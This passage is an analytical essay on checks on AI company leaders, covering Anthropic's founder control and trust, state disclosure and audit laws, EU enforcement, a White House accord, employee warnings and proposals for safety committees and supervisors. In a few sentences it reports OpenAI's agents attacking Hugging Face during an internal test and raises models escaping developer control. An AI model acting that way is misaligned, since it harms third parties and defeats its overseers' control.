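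The two companies also differ in how much of their value they have set aside for the public. The Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring. Anthropic has issued 847 million shares, just under 5% of the company, to a subsidiary with a public benefit purpose. They are worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Each time the share price rises by half, the board may add up to another 2%. The subsidiary can share wealth but not restrain the founders, because its Anthropic shares carry no votes and Anthropic owns it outright.

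A listing would put new pressure on OpenAI's arrangement. The investors who pressed for its restructuring were few enough to negotiate with the company directly, and their contracts set deadlines. Public stockholders would be too scattered to negotiate this way, but they could sell their shares in minutes. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could only guess how much the board's action had cost them. After a listing, they could check the share price every day to see how a decision by the Foundation had affected their savings.

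### Protection from investors is also protection from removal

The best argument for founder control at an AI company is that investors would otherwise choose the directors and dismiss those who gave up too much profit. A chief executive who expects to be fired for delaying a model may release it instead. Founder LLC removes that fear for as long as Class F lasts, however much stock Anthropic sells. Amodei could delay training in November without asking the investors who had bought shares eleven days earlier. But the shares rose on the day of the announcement, so this was not yet a case of founders holding out against investors' objections.

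The same votes protect founders who are reckless, mistaken or exhausted. They would protect a founder group that kept calling itself careful while it abandoned one precaution after another to stay at the frontier. Critics already describe the withdrawal of the pledge to pause in this way. Investors might well have tolerated such a group anyway, as long as it was profitable, but founder control removes the chance that they would step in once the risks threatened their own money.

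How bad this is depends on which directors the Trust chooses. If it chooses three who are independent and well informed, and a seventh who will listen to them, the founders are protected from the market, but the board can still criticize them or, in an extreme case, dismiss them. If it chooses people who defer to Amodei, the founders answer to nobody inside the company. The Trust has helped select capable directors, but it has never publicly opposed the founders, and it appears to have accepted the autumn changes that strengthened them.

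Anthropic could have protected its mission from investors without giving the founders so much power. It could have let the Trust elect four directors without anyone's consent and let holders of ordinary shares elect the other three, which would still have left investors in a minority. The founders could answer that five trustees with no stake in the company and little technical knowledge of AI might panic, as the founders may think OpenAI's directors did, and that people who understand the models should be able to stop them. Fried and his co-author Reiter have given that worry some support. But it supports letting the founders slow the Trust down, perhaps by requiring notice and a hearing, rather than letting a committee reject the Trust's nominee indefinitely.

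Founder control will not last forever. KSL reported that once most of the founders have left and Class F has ended, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Stockholders could then replace only some of the directors each year, and the Trust would still elect a majority. The company would therefore remain well protected from investors, even though it built much of that protection for the founders.

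thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. He also expects the founders' control to outlast the singularity, the point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can follow, at least as Anthropic foresees its timing. If the forecast is right, the founders will make the decisions that matter most, and the trustees will gain their full power only afterwards.

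## 2024–2026: laws, auditors and employees as checks on company leaders

Even when founders control the votes at a company, a legislature can make them open their records to an auditor, and employees can publish what they know or threaten to leave. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, came to believe that a company's internal checks would not be enough without the law.

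### Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that governments should write rules for the whole AI industry. They had once hoped that OpenAI could govern itself, because its nonprofit board could lawfully put the mission ahead of profit, but their experience convinced them that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies, or protect large ones from competition if those large companies helped write the rules.

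Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, replied in the same magazine within days. They cited the law firm's review of the episode and said they had found Altman forthcoming. They defended Altman but did not refute the general argument, since an honest chief executive faces the same competitors as a dishonest one. But Toner and McCauley had based that argument on a single company and a dismissal that their own board had prepared poorly.

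McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested later that year that governments could use regulation to strengthen company governance. A regulator might inspect a company's safety tests less often if the company had a strong mission guardian, or prefer such companies when awarding contracts. At the extreme, the government could allow only companies with an approved structure to develop advanced AI. It could also appoint one or a few directors, who would learn what managers were planning and have some say in it.

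All of this depends on regulators knowing which structures work, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. Putting a government director on a company's board also looks less attractive after the defence department's dispute with Anthropic, because that director would have been present while the board decided whether to refuse the government's demands.

### Laws that require disclosure

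Legislators at first tried to ban dangerous releases. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

The laws that survived mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, became the template. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In California and Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute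 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come about in a way the law lists, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

These laws make a company's voluntary policy legally binding, but the company still writes the policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes a vague policy can more easily argue that it complied.

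### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls, and explains each failure. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Readers may not be able to obtain the redacted parts, because the law exempts some of the information from public records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

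If such a law had existed in 2023 and OpenAI had included its promise of 20% of its computing power in its framework, an auditor could have asked how the company counted the 20%, compared the figure with its records, and reported the shortfall.

The same audit would have done little to preserve Anthropic's pledge to pause. A company may change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic publicly explained its decision when it dropped the pledge. The auditor would then have checked the company against the weaker policy.

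Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors must be free of financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but they have long-established standards for what to count. AI safety auditors have few such standards, and several new models may appear between annual audits.

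The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, are small for companies of this size. At its July 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. A listed company could lose far more from a bad audit, through a fall in its share price or a lawsuit by its investors.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments ruled out private lawsuits, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, and addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and trade secrets. The bill then passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to none.

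### California's auditors and Europe's powers

California has started to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. He also signed AB 1405, which according to CIO Dive creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary, so developers don't have to use these bodies.

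An early draft of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that if an approved body had certified a model that caused an injury, courts would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the clause, which removed the risk of companies seeking an easy certificate to protect themselves in court. Certification is now a mark of approval that customers or insurers may or may not ask for.

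Payment is a problem even for reputable evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news story on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A less cooperative company could have made the investigation much harder, though this does not show that METR softened its findings.

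The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market.

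| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine | What officials can do about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Receive reports and seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Receive reports and seek fines |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | The same, with an annual audit from 2028 |
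| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Test it and require its withdrawal from the EU market |

None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model or lets an official halt a training run or an internal test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and a reporting deadline could not have made OpenAI report the attack before it knew about it.

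To change what happens inside a laboratory, an official has to persuade a judge under some other law, as California's attorney general is trying to do. In Europe, the Commission could keep a dangerous model from customers, but the developer could still use it in California to build the next one.

### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary promises, and the Trump administration opposed state laws such as the one in Illinois. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force, so a company cannot be fined or sued for breaking it.

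Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton can ask the companies what they have done, and they have reason to stay on good terms with him because the government is a customer and a possible regulator. But the accord gives him no power to reject an auditor or require a committee to stop a release.

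Some of the promises also required little new action from some companies. OpenAI's nonprofit already had a committee that could halt releases, and Anthropic's board had set up its safety committee in the spring. Meta and xAI had more to change. The accord could still be useful if a company publishes an auditor's report that embarrasses it, or if a later law makes the promises binding. Until then, it may mainly give opponents of stricter laws something to cite.

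### Employees who know and employees who own

Enforcing laws and auditing companies both require knowing what happens inside them, and employees usually know first. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo kept his equity.

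While the provision remained secret, it made OpenAI's staff cautious without the company having to take anyone's shares. An employee deciding whether to warn the public had to weigh an uncertain benefit to strangers against a definite loss to her own family.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop using such agreements, to provide an anonymous way of reaching the board and regulators, and not to punish people who spoke publicly after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

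The state laws partly close that gap. Once a company has a legal duty to follow its safety framework, an employee who reveals that it hasn't is reporting a violation. Illinois forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing this, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53 mainly protects employees whose work includes managing these risks, so an engineer on a product team who sees the same problem may have less protection. An employee who believes the framework itself is too weak still has no violation to report.

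Larger groups of employees have also tried to influence their leaders. In 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, which several of the companies opposed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff signed a letter on the pace of AI development. Amodei published his call for a slowdown two months later. He would have found it harder to propose a delay if his staff had wanted to go faster, though the timing does not show that the letter changed his mind.

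Staff have the most power when they are hard to replace, agree with one another and can say exactly what they want. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It was worth very little to a company of Google's size, so the protesters' shares were never at risk. OpenAI's staff were just as united in 2023, but they used their power to get their chief executive reinstated and to save a valuable share sale.

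Employees' willingness to accept a check on their company depends partly on how much money they could lose. Suppose an employee owns $2 million of shares. She may accept a safety delay that lowers the company's value by 5% and costs her $100,000. But if a board's action threatens to destroy the company, she could lose the full $2 million.

Owning shares does not always give employees a reason to want faster development. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, which would have made the same employee $318,000 richer. She might be less supportive of a delay that investors disliked. An employee who has sold her shares, or whose remaining shares are a small part of her wealth, is freer to object, but she may also be closer to leaving.

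### Three proposals for stronger checks

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state corporate law require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board, modeled on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. Three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, would arrange regular audits and recommend a system for ensuring that managers follow the rules.

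The committee would be part of the board, so the people who already choose directors could choose its members. At a company like Meta, that means the founder. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association publish a list of candidates on its website. This would help small companies find experts, but candidates who wanted more board seats would have a reason not to upset investors.

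The rest of the board could also reject the committee's advice. The expertise requirement would still change something, since press reports name no AI safety researcher among the members of Anthropic's safety committee. Because the rule would be part of state corporate law, a company that disliked it might be able to reincorporate in a state without such a rule.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. An AI company could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the company's model could not sue the company unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

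Ball prefers this to ordinary lawsuits because a general-purpose technology has so many uses that he thinks AI developers would face an impossible burden if they were liable for everything people did with their models. Fraud victims, similarly, cannot sue the telephone company for carrying the call. He also doubts that randomly chosen judges and juries would set sensible technical standards. Competing regulators could try different methods and update them faster than a government agency could.

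Competition could also reward lenient regulators, since each company would pick its own. Ball proposes that the commission revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores violations. That works only if the commission learns of the violations, and closing a lenient regulator would leave its clients looking for another.

Ball's scheme would not protect developers from every kind of claim. In 2025 he said that if a model escaped from OpenAI's tests and began defrauding people, the company should probably be liable. On that reasoning, his scheme would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over Hugging Face.

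In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish who inside can stop a model, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A company could do this within days and without a new law. Each answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and an example of a stop that someone has used or tested, though a company that has never stopped anything may say so.

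OpenAI could already name the chair of its safety committee and the date the committee gained its authority. It would still need to provide a number, such as how many decisions changed after the committee objected, and describe a case in which the committee used or tested its power. Anthropic would have to say that no trustee can block any company decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues consider publication only a first step. They argue that an evaluator inside a company, even one with an employee's access, is not yet a supervisor. A bank supervisor can follow a warning with an order, and the bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. They propose paying AI supervisors from a pool funded by all the companies and giving them a contractual right to stop a short list of actions, such as letting agents operate outside a sealed test. This right would take effect only once enough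 companies had signed, so that no company had to slow down alone.

Legal powers can fail as a check if regulators don't use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, until the bank collapsed in 2023. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea. However, a company could publish its answers without buying anything.

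| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can ignore the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The company | The company | The company, if it accepts publicity and possible fines |
| Safety committee (Fan and Nguyen) | Those who choose the board | The company | The rest of the board |
| Private regulator (Ball) | The company, from a licensed list | Not fixed in the outline | A company that stays out and risks lawsuits |
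| Published answers (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Nobody at first | The company | Everyone, at a cost in reputation |
| Supervisor under contract (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | An independent body | A shared pool | A company that does not sign or later withdraws |

The supervisor has the best arrangements for appointment and pay, but it needs the agreement of the companies it would restrain. Illinois's audit is the only check in the table that a company cannot legally decline, but the company chooses its auditor. A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping the audit compulsory and having the state assign auditors from California's register and pay them from fees. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to run its law, so it would have a system for collecting them.

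### Money for and against the laws

Investors and company leaders also spend heavily to influence whether such laws pass. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. WIRED reported that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. The New York Times reported that Meta separately put $65 million into state elections.

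Leading the Future argues that different rules in every state would slow American companies and help China, and that Congress should set one national standard. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other legislators can also see a campaign against one sponsor as a warning that they might be targeted for a similar bill.

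Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The company said its opponents had vast resources, while few organised groups represented people who wanted sensible rules. Critics, including David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Established companies can afford audits more easily than new rivals can, but the $500 million revenue threshold weakens the charge because it spares the smallest companies the heaviest duties.

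The two sides disagree less about the content of the rules than their spending suggests. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical apart from the audit, and that OpenAI endorses them as the basis of a national standard. It is harder to say whether a federal law would keep the states' requirements or replace them with weaker ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

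Political donations give investors influence even over companies that founders control. A fund that cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still help elect the people who will decide what those founders must disclose. The sums are also large compared with the cost of investigations. Anthropic's donation alone would have covered the computing for 50 investigations like METR's, and the money Leading the Future raised in 2025 would have covered it for more than 300.
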